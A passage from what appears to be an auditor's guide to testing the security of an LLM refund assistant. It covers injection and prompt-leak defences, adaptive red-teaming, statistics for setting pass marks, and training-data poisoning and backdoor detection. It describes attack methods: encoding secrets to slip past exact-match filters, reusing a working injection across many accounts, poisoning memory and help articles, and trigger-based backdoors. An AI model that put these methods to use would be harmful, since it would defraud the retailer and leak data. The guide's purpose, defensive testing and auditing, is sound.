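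After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked good. The one that stated its security rules both before and after the other instructions had leaked something in only 0.4% of cases, and none of those leaks was serious. In longer runs, all five defences that relied on a single method other than output filtering leaked secrets, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. A test of 250 messages would have missed all five failures, which came suddenly after long periods in which almost nothing leaked.

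Output filtering, in which ordinary code blocks any reply that contains text from the system instructions, was the only defence that prevented all leaks. It leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks on its own, or in three more when combined with all the other defences. The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of that size come to 30,000. With every defence except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions, but none extracted a complete secret.

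The count of zero leaks shows that no attacker could stop the filter from blocking exact matches, but it doesn't show that the secrets were safe. Both the filter and the program that counted leaks looked for exact text. If the assistant had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it in code, the filter would have let it through and the program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both have this weakness.

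The tests also covered only direct attacks in single messages. They did not include instructions hidden in documents, attacks that build up over several messages, or the misuse of tools, so the result provides no evidence about wrongful refunds.

The researchers, most of whom work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, conclude that security boundaries belong in application code. That is good advice, but code alone isn't enough. The first defence to fail was an input filter that combined coded rules with a model. It had to catch every possible way of asking for a secret, whereas the output filter only had to match a short list of known text. A refund limit in the gateway is more like the output filter, because it only has to check one number.

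### Choosing among the four kinds of test

Tests that use stronger attacks tend to cost more, require more access and support stronger claims.

| Test | Cost | Access needed | What the auditor can claim if nothing gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static set | Low; easy to rerun | The customer's channels and the test ledger | This version resisted these known attacks |
| Varied static set | Some skilled work to rewrite and translate attacks | The same | It also resisted these variations |
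| Automated adaptive attack | Dozens to thousands of tries per target, and a model to write them | A test copy and a reliable sign of success; ideally also the defence's design and scores | This search, with this budget and information, found no working attack |
| Human experts | Days of expert time, or prize money | A test copy they can watch at work, with a briefing on its defences | These people, with this time and information, found no working attack |

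None of these requires access to the rented model's internal values; only gradient methods do. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable for attacking language models and generally recommend the other three.

The retailer can easily give testers more information than an outsider would have, and this often makes the test stronger. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a different task and compares the actions from the two runs. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% with full information. But more information doesn't always help an automated search. When Ma and colleagues gave their search the reason each attack had failed and the internal scores from the detector PIGuard, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The search had focused on getting past the detector and produced attacks that worked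 less well on the agent. If the budget allows, the auditor should run the search both with and without the extra information.

### How much effort a real attacker would make

Few real attackers have the resources of a team from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A retailer might reasonably object that its attackers are people who want $50 for a kettle, and that testing against anyone stronger would waste money.

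This argument has some merit. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses a later public contest that CAISI worked on with Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made more than 240,000 attempts. Only 0.5% to 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. So most attempts fail, even when people have a good reason to try. An attacker who has to open an account and submit a ticket for each attempt may well give up, or somebody may notice.

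But successful attacks often don't take much effort. When Nasr and colleagues' search found a working attack, it took a median of 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and defence. AutoDojo needed only six rounds of revision, and its success rate against PIGuard fell only from 28.0% to 26.2% when the cheaper DeepSeek-v4-Flash wrote the attacks instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker can also practise elsewhere, for instance on a rough copy of the assistant built with the same rented model, and then send the retailer only the attacks that worked.

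A working attack can also be worth more than one refund. The gateway's limits allow each account at most $100 a month in automatic refunds, so someone who used the same attack from 500 accounts could take $50,000 a month. That would justify several days' work, even if the typical dishonest customer would never bother. One person can also develop the attack and sell it to others.

The objection is therefore a good reason to limit the strength of the test, but not to settle for a static set. A sensible rule is that the testers should make at least as much effort as an attacker would for the largest prize available, with at least as much information as the attacker could get. In practice:

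- If the worst outcome is minor and easy to reverse, such as a rude reply, a varied static set is enough.
- If an attack could cost money or expose personal data, but other controls limit the total, the auditor should add an automated adaptive attack with a baseline.
- If the loss could be very large, affect many people or be impossible to reverse, the auditor should also use human experts and brief them fully on the defences.
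- If the organisation could not accept the outcome even once, no low success rate is good enough. It needs a fixed rule outside the model, which the auditor tests directly, and the experts should look for a way round it.

The refund assistant belongs in the second group as long as the gateway enforces both the $50 limit and the cap on the number of refunds per account. If the retailer raised the automatic limit to $5,000, the same 500 accounts could take $5 million, and the auditor would need to bring in human experts before relying on the filter.

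## How many trials to run and where to set the pass mark

After choosing the attacks, the auditor decides how many trials to run and how many attacks may succeed (the pass mark). The auditor has to set the pass mark first, because a stricter one requires more trials.

### Deriving the pass mark

The tolerable rate is the highest attack success rate that the organisation has agreed to accept. For the refund assistant, it is the 2% in the table of tests, or $1,000 ÷ ($50 × 1,000 tickets). In general:

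tolerable rate = acceptable loss ÷ (loss per success × number of attacks)

The retailer chose the acceptable loss and the $50 refund limit, but it can only estimate the number of attacks. If 4,000 malicious tickets arrived each month, no more than 0.5% could succeed without losses exceeding $1,000. The auditor should therefore ask where the estimate comes from, and whether it would still hold if someone published a working attack. With the original estimate, raising the refund limit to $100 would lower the tolerable rate to 1%, and the test would need about twice as many trials.

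### What a clean test can show

Suppose the auditor sends 60 attack tickets and none produces a refund. If 2% of such tickets worked, all 60 would still fail about 30% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the assistant meets the limit.

The upper confidence bound puts a number on the remaining doubt. It is the highest true success rate still reasonably compatible with the results. By convention, "reasonably" means that a result this good would occur at least 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the bound after a clean test:

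p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Trials, all failed | Upper bound | Approximation (3/n) | Monthly loss at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% | $2,435 |
| 149 | 1.99% | 2.01% | $995 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | $497 |

The assistant passes if the upper bound is below the tolerable rate, so the retailer needs 149 trials with no successful attacks. A longer test can still pass with one successful attack in 236 trials, two in 313 or three in 386.

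In the earlier example, three of 200 tickets led to wrongful refunds, even assuming the approver rejected every request that the gateway held. The observed rate of 1.5% is below the 2% limit, but the upper bound is 3.8%, so the assistant fails. Its true rate may still be below 2%, but the test hasn't shown that it is.

Short tests often fail good assistants. If the true rate is 0.5%, a quarter of the limit, the assistant has only a 47% chance of passing a 149-trial test that allows no successes. Its chance rises to 87% with 386 trials and three successes allowed, so a retailer that trusts its controls should prefer the longer test.

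The auditor has to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose the auditor planned 149 trials, saw one success, and then ran another 87 without a success. One success in 236 trials looks like a pass, but extending the test this way gives every assistant two chances to pass. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 2% will then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions raise that figure more.

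The test plan should also state how the bound is calculated. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a study of automated attacks, reports an upper bound of 2.6% for two attacks that never succeeded in 144 trials, while the formula above gives 2.1%. Both are 95% figures, but the study uses a Wilson interval, a two-sided range that allows for error in both directions and so has a higher upper end. By that method the retailer would need 189 clean trials. Either method is defensible if the auditor chooses it before seeing the results.

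### Repeating the same attack

These formulas assume that the trials are independent, which repeated runs of one attack usually aren't. Suppose the 300 clean trials were 30 distinct attacks run 10 times each. If the filter detects an attack the first time, it will probably detect it the other nine times too, so those runs add little evidence.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per design and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same design. A correlation of 0 means the runs are independent, and 1 means they always agree. With 10 runs per design and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 trials are then equivalent to only about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 5.3%, which turns an apparent pass into a fail.

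| Correlation within a design | Effective number of trials | Upper bound | Result at a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | Pass |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | Pass |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | Fail |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | Fail |

At a correlation of 0.5, the retailer would need about 82 designs with 10 runs each. Running the original 30 designs more often wouldn't help, because they would be worth at most 60 independent trials however many times they were repeated. But the auditor could pass the assistant with 300 trials by running 100 designs three times each, which would bring the upper bound to just under 2%. Writing 100 designs takes more work than writing 30, but running the trials would cost the same.

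When no attack succeeds, the auditor can't estimate the correlation from the results, because every run of every design ended the same way. The auditor has to assume a value or take one from a pilot in which some attacks succeed, such as a run with the filter off, though the correlation may be different with the filter on.

Published results give some idea of how much correlation to assume between attempts at the same scenario. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its report on how it tested the model, describes 110 web-browsing scenarios with planted attacks and 10 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in 10 scenarios. If the successes had been independent, they would have been spread over about 26 scenarios. A beta-binomial model, a standard statistical model that lets the success rate vary between scenarios, gives a correlation of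 about 0.4. In a test of screen control, all five successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 came from one of 14 scenarios. So 0.5 is a reasonable assumption for the retailer, and an auditor who wants to use 0.1 should have evidence for it.

The same correction applies when no attempt succeeds. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports no successes in 129 browsing scenarios, with 10 attempts at each and its strongest safeguards on. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.2%. It rises to 1.3% with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same scenario, and to 2.3% if those attempts always have the same outcome.

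Designs can also resemble each other. The 200 tickets in the earlier example were all variations on white text in a receipt, so a filter that can read white text might stop every one of them. The auditor should count two attacks as separate designs only if a control could plausibly stop one and miss the other.

### An attacker who keeps trying

If one success is enough to count, repetition alone can make any jailbreak look more effective. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^100). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) does the same calculation for a published method that makes 392 attempts per harmful request and gets 98%.

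Repeating attempts raises the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once, but not the share of attempts that succeed. In one experiment, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sends each of 50 harmful requests to a model 100 times, without a jailbreak, and records one success or failure per request. The success rate is therefore out of 50, even though the model produced 5,000 answers. An auditor can do very little with a success rate unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

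Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts. The table below compares four of these results with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the other two from the Opus 5 system card.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
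|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models. In each row, the attack success rate rises more slowly over repeated attempts than it would if attempts were independent, because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. The simple formula therefore overestimates how often a persistent attacker succeeds, but it is still much closer than the single-attempt rate, which can be many times too low.

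The last two rows use a benchmark that Gray Swan, a security company, built from attacks in the public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). On a later, larger version of the benchmark, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time after one attempt and 1.0% after 15, so even for a model this resistant, the additional attempts raised the success rate tenfold.

For the retailer, the 2% limit on tickets already counts a persistent attacker's failures, because each ticket the attacker sends is one of the 1,000. The risk rises after a success, when the attacker stops experimenting and resends the attack that worked. In another test of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, with detectors checking what the model read. The attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, almost exactly the retailer's limit, but succeeded at least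 once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

An average of 2% therefore protects the retailer only if real attackers send roughly the same mix of attacks as the auditor. If one design works 70% of the time and somebody sends 1,000 copies of it, the retailer loses $35,000, unless the limit on refunds per account stops the attack or a person notices and stops it. The auditor should report the success rate of the most successful design next to the average.

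Some harms are too serious to judge by an average success rate. Suppose an attack could reveal another customer's address, and the retailer wants at most a 5% chance of a disclosure over 100 attempts. The success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.05%, and demonstrating that would take about 5,800 independent trials with no successful attack. It takes far less work to have the gateway refuse to look up other customers' records and to test that rule directly. OWASP also warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes just because they seldom appear in tests.

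The retailer partly controls how many attempts an attacker gets. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams attacked an email assistant. Teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against text classifiers, and 506 against a language model used as the detector. The counts varied enormously, and the averages exclude teams that never succeeded. If the retailer suspended an account after ten flagged tickets, an attacker who failed 89 times before succeeding would need about nine accounts, assuming the detector flagged the failures. The auditor can check whether the suspension happens and how easily the same person can open another account.

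### Who counts the successes

Miscounting a successful attack can matter more than any of these corrections. For refunds, the auditor can count payments in the ledger, so an automated grader is unnecessary. Anthropic's browsing tests similarly use a program in each test environment to check whether the attack succeeded.

Other harms, such as the assistant inventing a returns policy or writing a convincing fraudulent notice, leave no such record, so the text itself has to be judged. With thousands of trials, the judge is usually another language model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, sensibly uses a program to decide the result wherever an attack leaves a reliable trace, such as a scam link in a summary, and a model to answer a strict yes-or-no question about the rest.

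Even a ledger check can miss refunds if the retailer sends them overnight, after the check has run, or records store credit somewhere else. Before the test, the auditor should deliberately issue one wrongful refund and confirm that the check counts it. The auditor should also send clean receipts for the same out-of-date order, because the assistant may sometimes refund it without any attack. *Confidently Wrong* subtracts such spontaneous behaviour from its success rates. But the retailer loses money with or without an attack, so its auditor should report ordinary mistakes separately rather than discard them.

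A model grader can count a failed attack as a success or miss a real one. When successes are rare, a person can easily catch the false ones by reading every trial the grader flagged. Missed successes are more dangerous to an auditor because they make the control look better than it is. Deep and colleagues call their text-matching score "conservative" because it errs towards missing leaks rather than reporting false ones. That is cautious for researchers who want to show that an attack works, but it could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a defence works.

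To check a grader, two people should independently label a set of trials without seeing the grader's verdicts, then settle their disagreements. The auditor then compares the grader's verdicts with these labels. The most important measure is the share of successful attacks that the grader detects. Overall agreement is a poor measure because, if 98% of attacks fail, a grader that marks every attack as a failure matches the labels 98% of the time but misses every successful attack.

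Measuring that share takes many real successes, and the main test may not contain enough. The auditor can use the baseline run with the filter off, where more attacks succeed. Attacks that get past the filter may look different, though, so the auditor should include any that turn up. Reading a random 60 of the trials marked as failures is not enough. If a person finds no missed successes among them, the upper bound on the share of trials marked as failures that were really successes is 4.9%, so the auditor has learned no more than from a 60-trial test with no grader.

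Once the auditor has these labels, correcting the rate is simple. Let q be the success rate according to the grader, s the share of real successes it catches, and f the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. The true rate p is then:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

If a person has removed the false successes, f is zero and the formula becomes q ÷ s. Suppose the grader caught 40 of 50 known successes, so s is 80%. An observed rate of 2% then becomes 2.5%. The upper bound after 149 clean trials also rises, from just under 2% to 2.5%, and the auditor would need 186 clean trials to bring it back below 2%.

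The 80% is an estimate, and 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true figure slightly below 70%. At 70%, the upper bound after 149 clean trials would be 2.8%. Redesigning a test so that success leaves a record is often worth the trouble. For example, the auditor could put a unique fake address in another test customer's file and search every reply for it, although the search would miss the address if the assistant encoded it.

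### Why audit sampling is only a partial guide

Financial auditors have long used the same arithmetic, and "tolerable rate" is their term. They commonly test 25 to 60 items for a control that people operate many times a day. If they find no lapses, the upper bound on the lapse rate is 11.3% for 25 items and 4.9% for 60. Samples of this size can be enough when a lapse seldom causes a loss and other controls would catch the error, but they are too small for a filter with a tolerable rate of 2%.

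Auditors often test an automated control once for each kind of transaction. This suits the gateway's refund limit or a password rule, but not the filter, because even an attack that worked half the time would fail in half of such tests.

Ordinary sampling suits the approval of refunds above $50. The auditor can obtain a list of the year's approvals, compare it with the payment ledger to make sure nothing is missing, and choose 60 at random. Because every approval has the same chance of selection, the result applies to the whole year.

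No complete list of attacks exists. An auditor can draw 149 designs at random from a library and calculate a valid upper bound for that library, but an attacker can use an attack outside it. The formulas above apply only to attacks like the ones sampled and can't be used to estimate the probability that somebody will invent a better one.

Anthropic's coding tests show how large that gap can be. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 8,000 attempts on Claude Opus 5, without the extra detectors, and 2.68% succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios, where 90.93% of attempts succeeded. The success rate against Fable 5.1 rose from 9.26% to 56.87%, so Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but more vulnerable against the second.

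In the second test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came from requests that safety classifiers had passed to an older model. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's advantage unrealistic, because Gray Swan had trained it on the test scenarios. But attacks also succeeded when Opus 5 itself responded, and running the first attacker another 8,000 times would only have measured the lower figure more precisely.

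The auditor should therefore state the source of the attacks beside every upper bound. Once the bound is well below the limit, testing a different kind of attack is a better use of the remaining budget than running more trials of the same kind.

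## Testing controls against poisoned data and models

An auditor can test for prompt injection by sending attacks to the assistant and counting the refunds it issues. This works poorly for poisoning, because a poisoned model may behave normally in every trial unless the auditor uses the attacker's trigger. The auditor therefore has to identify where someone could have tampered with the data or the model and check each place separately.

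| Where poison enters | Who can control it | Evidence the retailer can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's training data | The model provider | Audit reports, model documentation and contract terms, but rarely the data |
| Fine-tuning data | Whoever does the fine-tuning | If that is the retailer: the data, its sources, access logs and training records |
| Model files | The provider until release, then anyone who stores or copies them | Hashes, signatures and scan results, but none for a model rented over the internet |
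| Retrieved documents | The retailer | Edit records, approvals, the search index and a live test |
| Stored memory | The retailer, although customers supply much of the content | The memory records and a live test |

Most of the testing time should go to the last two rows, retrieved documents and stored memory, because they are the easiest places to attack and the ones where the retailer can get the best evidence. Changing a help article takes one editor's login, while poisoning the base model means getting documents past the provider's filters long before the retailer uses the model.

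### The three cases of MDS-01

Control MDS-01 of the AI Controls Matrix covers the security of the training pipeline, which is the data, code and computers that produce a model. The Cloud Security Alliance gives application providers different audit steps depending on how much training they do.

In the first case, the company, like the retailer, uses a model as supplied. Under the guidelines, training security is "not directly applicable" here. The auditor reviews how the application connects to the model, then checks whether the company investigated the provider's training security by reading its contracts, certifications and audit reports.

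In the second case, the company fine-tunes the model, so it is directly responsible for that part of the training. The auditor examines the fine-tuning code, where the data came from, who could change it, and the measures meant to prevent poisoning. The company must still investigate the provider of the base model.

If the retailer fine-tuned its model on old support chats, customers would have written much of the training data. An attacker could add examples just by opening tickets. The auditor should ask how the retailer chose the chats, and whether one that ended in a wrongful refund could have entered the training data as an example of good service.

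The third case, in which the company trains a model fully, is rare. The auditor then follows the guidelines for model providers instead.

In the first case, an auditor may wrongly mark poisoning as another party's responsibility. Two other controls still apply to the retailer's help articles. DSP-21 covers preventing and detecting poisoning, and DSP-23 covers the integrity of data, including data used to augment a model. But the ten audit steps under DSP-21 deal with matters such as access controls, monitoring and staff training. None includes planting a document and observing the effect, so the auditor has to add that test.

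### What hashes, signatures and scans establish

When a company runs a model on its own computers, the auditor can examine the model file. The Matrix calls for several kinds of evidence about such files, and each proves less than people often assume.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents | The file is identical to the one whose hash somebody recorded | Poison that was already in the file |
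| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Poison planted before signing, or a stolen key |
| File scan | The scanner recognised no malicious code | Harmful behaviour in the weights, the numbers the model learned in training |
| Provenance record | Where the data and model came from, according to whoever kept the record | A false or incomplete record, or a poisoned source |

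A valid signature shows only that a file has not changed since it was signed. If an attacker poisoned the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and the provider then signed the finished model, the signature would still be valid.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file, which can run as soon as someone loads the file, from poisoned weights. Malware scanners help defend against the malware. Safer file formats, which control MDS-13 requires where applicable, also help, because some common formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when loaded. Neither scanners nor safer formats would reveal poisoned weights.

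The auditor reperforms the integrity checks on a test copy of the deployment system, using three altered copies of the model file. One has a single byte changed, one has its signature removed, and one is signed with a key the company doesn't trust. The system should refuse to load any of them. The auditor should also find out where the company keeps the reference hash. If it is in the same folder as the model, anyone who can replace the model file can replace the hash too.

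MDS-08 requires hash comparisons at least once a year or after any change of hands, whereas MDS-09 requires a signature check whenever the model changes hands or loads from storage. A company that made only the annual comparison could run a swapped file for months.

The retailer has no file for its rented model. But if its input filter is a trained model that runs on the retailer's own servers, the filter's model file needs the same checks.

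### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Earlier studies of data poisoning usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

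They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The goal was a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced nonsense. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smallest sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

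To measure the attack's success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the training data.

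The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a Llama model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. A retailer that fine-tunes its model therefore shouldn't expect adding more clean chats to protect it from a few hundred poisoned ones.

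The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model tested was much smaller than leading commercial ones. The study also didn't test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. It also doesn't prove that they could make one issue refunds.

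### What the 2026 follow-ups add

In a follow-up study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could get poisoned text into training data. They simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Of the simulated comments on those pages, 71.9% survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters used for an open training dataset. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 0.13% of the sampled pages would carry a simulated comment past the filters.

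At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would need to try about 190,000 pages. Most would have no comments section, so the attacker would post on only roughly 6,500. That is feasible with automated tools, although a commercial provider's filters may be stricter.

Another follow-up tested whether a backdoor could survive later training and cause a harmful action. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models from scratch with 0.1% poisoned data, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user could type innocently.

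With that trigger, the largest agent, at 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command for 92.7% of test requests. A request counted if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the agent did so for 10.5% of requests. The clean training barely weakened the stronger backdoor.

But a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the figure was 1.4% in a single training run. They did not try the more effective trigger with so few documents. Backdoors that cause harmful actions are clearly possible, but nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a reliable one.

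The two follow-ups also found opposite trends with model size. In the agent experiments, the success rate of the strongest backdoor rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and found that larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning, about 40% at 65 million parameters but under 15% at 709 million. The planted behaviours and the training differed between the studies, so it would be risky to extend either trend to a large commercial model. An auditor shouldn't accept a supplier's argument that its model is too big to poison.

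### Why reading a sample is not enough

A company might say that someone read 1,000 random training documents and found nothing wrong. Suppose the dataset has 10 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The chance that the sample contains even one of them is:

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^1,000 = 2.5%

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad document, the company would need to read about 120,000 documents, which would take 1,000 hours at 30 seconds each. In general, if K of N documents are bad, the required sample is about 3N/K.

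The reader also has to recognise the bad document. If readers miss half of the bad documents, the sample has to be twice as large. The most effective poison in the agent experiments was ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software fix that mentioned the trigger and the command in passing. It worked far better than poison written as chat transcripts, which a filter could detect more easily.

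Sampling works better on small datasets. If 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples were bad, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 92% chance of including at least one. With larger datasets, auditors learn more by finding out who could add documents and by searching the whole set automatically, for instance for unusual strings that appear in many places. Such a search could expose a rare trigger but probably not one that is an ordinary word.

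The retailer's help centre has only 400 articles, so a program can quickly compare every live article with its last approved version. DSP-23 requires the company to keep versions of its datasets, which makes this comparison possible. If one article had been altered, a random sample of 60 would include it only 15% of the time.

### Planting a false help article

A comparison shows whether anyone has altered an article. To test whether someone could, the auditor tries to plant a false article in a test copy of the application with the same import jobs, permissions and gateway rules as the live version.

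1. The auditor records how the assistant normally behaves. This might mean requesting a refund for a 60-day-old order in 20 different wordings, ten times each, and counting the refunds in the test ledger.
2. The auditor writes a version of the returns article that allows 300 days instead of 30, and adds a made-up code that appears nowhere else. Searching for the code will later find every copy. The article shouldn't contain instructions to the model, because that would make this a test of indirect prompt injection.
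3. The auditor submits the article by every route an attacker might have, such as an ordinary editor's login or a bulk import. An administrator's login would be a poor choice if it can skip approval by design. The auditor also submits a harmless article with a different code and has it properly approved.
4. After the import job has run, the auditor searches the index for both codes. If only the approved article is there, the approval step worked. If neither is there, the import job may simply have failed.
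5. The auditor repeats the refund requests and checks the log to see which documents the assistant retrieved. An article can be in the index but rank too low in the search results for the assistant to use it.
6. The auditor counts the refunds again and compares the total with the first count.
7. The auditor deletes the false article in the usual way, then searches for its code in the index, the caches and the assistant's saved memory. The auditor also rebuilds the index and searches again, in case an old copy returns, and repeats the refund requests.

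If the approval step blocks the article on every route, that control passes at the fourth step. The auditor should then put the article directly into the test index and continue, because the remaining steps test other controls.

Suppose the assistant paid two of the 200 requests before the change and 170 after it. That would mean little else prevents wrongful refunds if an unapproved edit gets through. A date check in the gateway would block those refunds, although the assistant might still tell customers that they had 300 days.

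The auditor should record how long each copy remained after the deletion, because the retailer could keep paying wrongful refunds after its staff believed they had fixed the problem.

For the rest of the audit period, the auditor compares the edit log with the approval records and lists every article that entered the index without approval.

### Access to the index and to stored memory

Somebody who can write directly to the index can bypass the editors' tool. The auditor obtains a list of every account with that permission, which may include an old import job or a former developer's key. In the test copy, the auditor tries to add, change and delete a document using each type of account. Only the accounts that run approved imports should succeed.

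The assistant's own account should have read-only access to documents. If it can change them, an attacker who manipulated the model once could alter the returns policy for everyone. The auditor also uses one test customer's access to search directly for another customer's tickets. The search should return nothing.

To test stored memory, the auditor uses a test customer's account to tell the assistant that a manager has extended that account's returns period, then ends the session and requests a refund in a new one. The auditor then makes the same request from a second customer's account. If the false claim helps the second customer, anyone can poison the memory that all customers share. If it helps only the first, the assistant is still accepting a customer's word as proof of a manager's approval. Finally, the auditor deletes the memory and repeats both requests.

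### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

Neither tests of the index nor ordinary tests of the model's ability can reveal a backdoor in the model's weights. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in the agent study averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Some tools look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents the scanner that Microsoft describes. The scanner prompts the model with special markers from the model's chat format, which can make the model reproduce memorised training text, including poisoned examples. It then extracts suspicious strings and tests how each one affects the model. The model's attention concentrates on a likely trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. Part of a trigger often activates the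 backdoor too, so the scanner may not need to find the exact string.

The researchers tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors they had planted. Microsoft reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms.

However, the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other types of backdoor. For example, a trigger that made an assistant more lenient about refunds, with replies worded differently each time, would probably be harder to find than one that always produced the same sentence.

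In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for the ones where the models' internal activity differs most. The trusted model has not learned the hidden behaviour, so large differences may point to that behaviour.

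The researchers scored the method on how well it ranked prompts related to the trigger above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored 0.91 on one planted jailbreak, where a random order scored 0.31. On a "sleeper agent" model it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include such prompts, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether a given collection does.

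Microsoft's scanner relies on backdoored models memorising their poisoning data. Haselhorst and colleagues also checked a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of such memorisation.

Detectors that do well in one study often do worse under other conditions. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that the success of several existing methods depended heavily on how intensively the attacker had trained the model on poisoned data. Backdoors were much harder to detect when this training was either more or less intensive than usual.

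*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT, a backdoor detector, on a kind of backdoor it was not designed for. On the kind it was designed for, BEAT had averaged 99.6%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. On the new kind, it scored high in only one of six test configurations, with 92.6%.

A clean scan therefore shows only that a specific version of a scanner checked a file with a specific hash and found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect. Suppose that one in 100 downloaded models has a backdoor and that the scanner finds 90% of them, with no false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor falls to about one in 1,000. But if half of the backdoors are of kinds the scanner cannot detect, and it finds 90% of the rest, the chance falls only to about one in 180.

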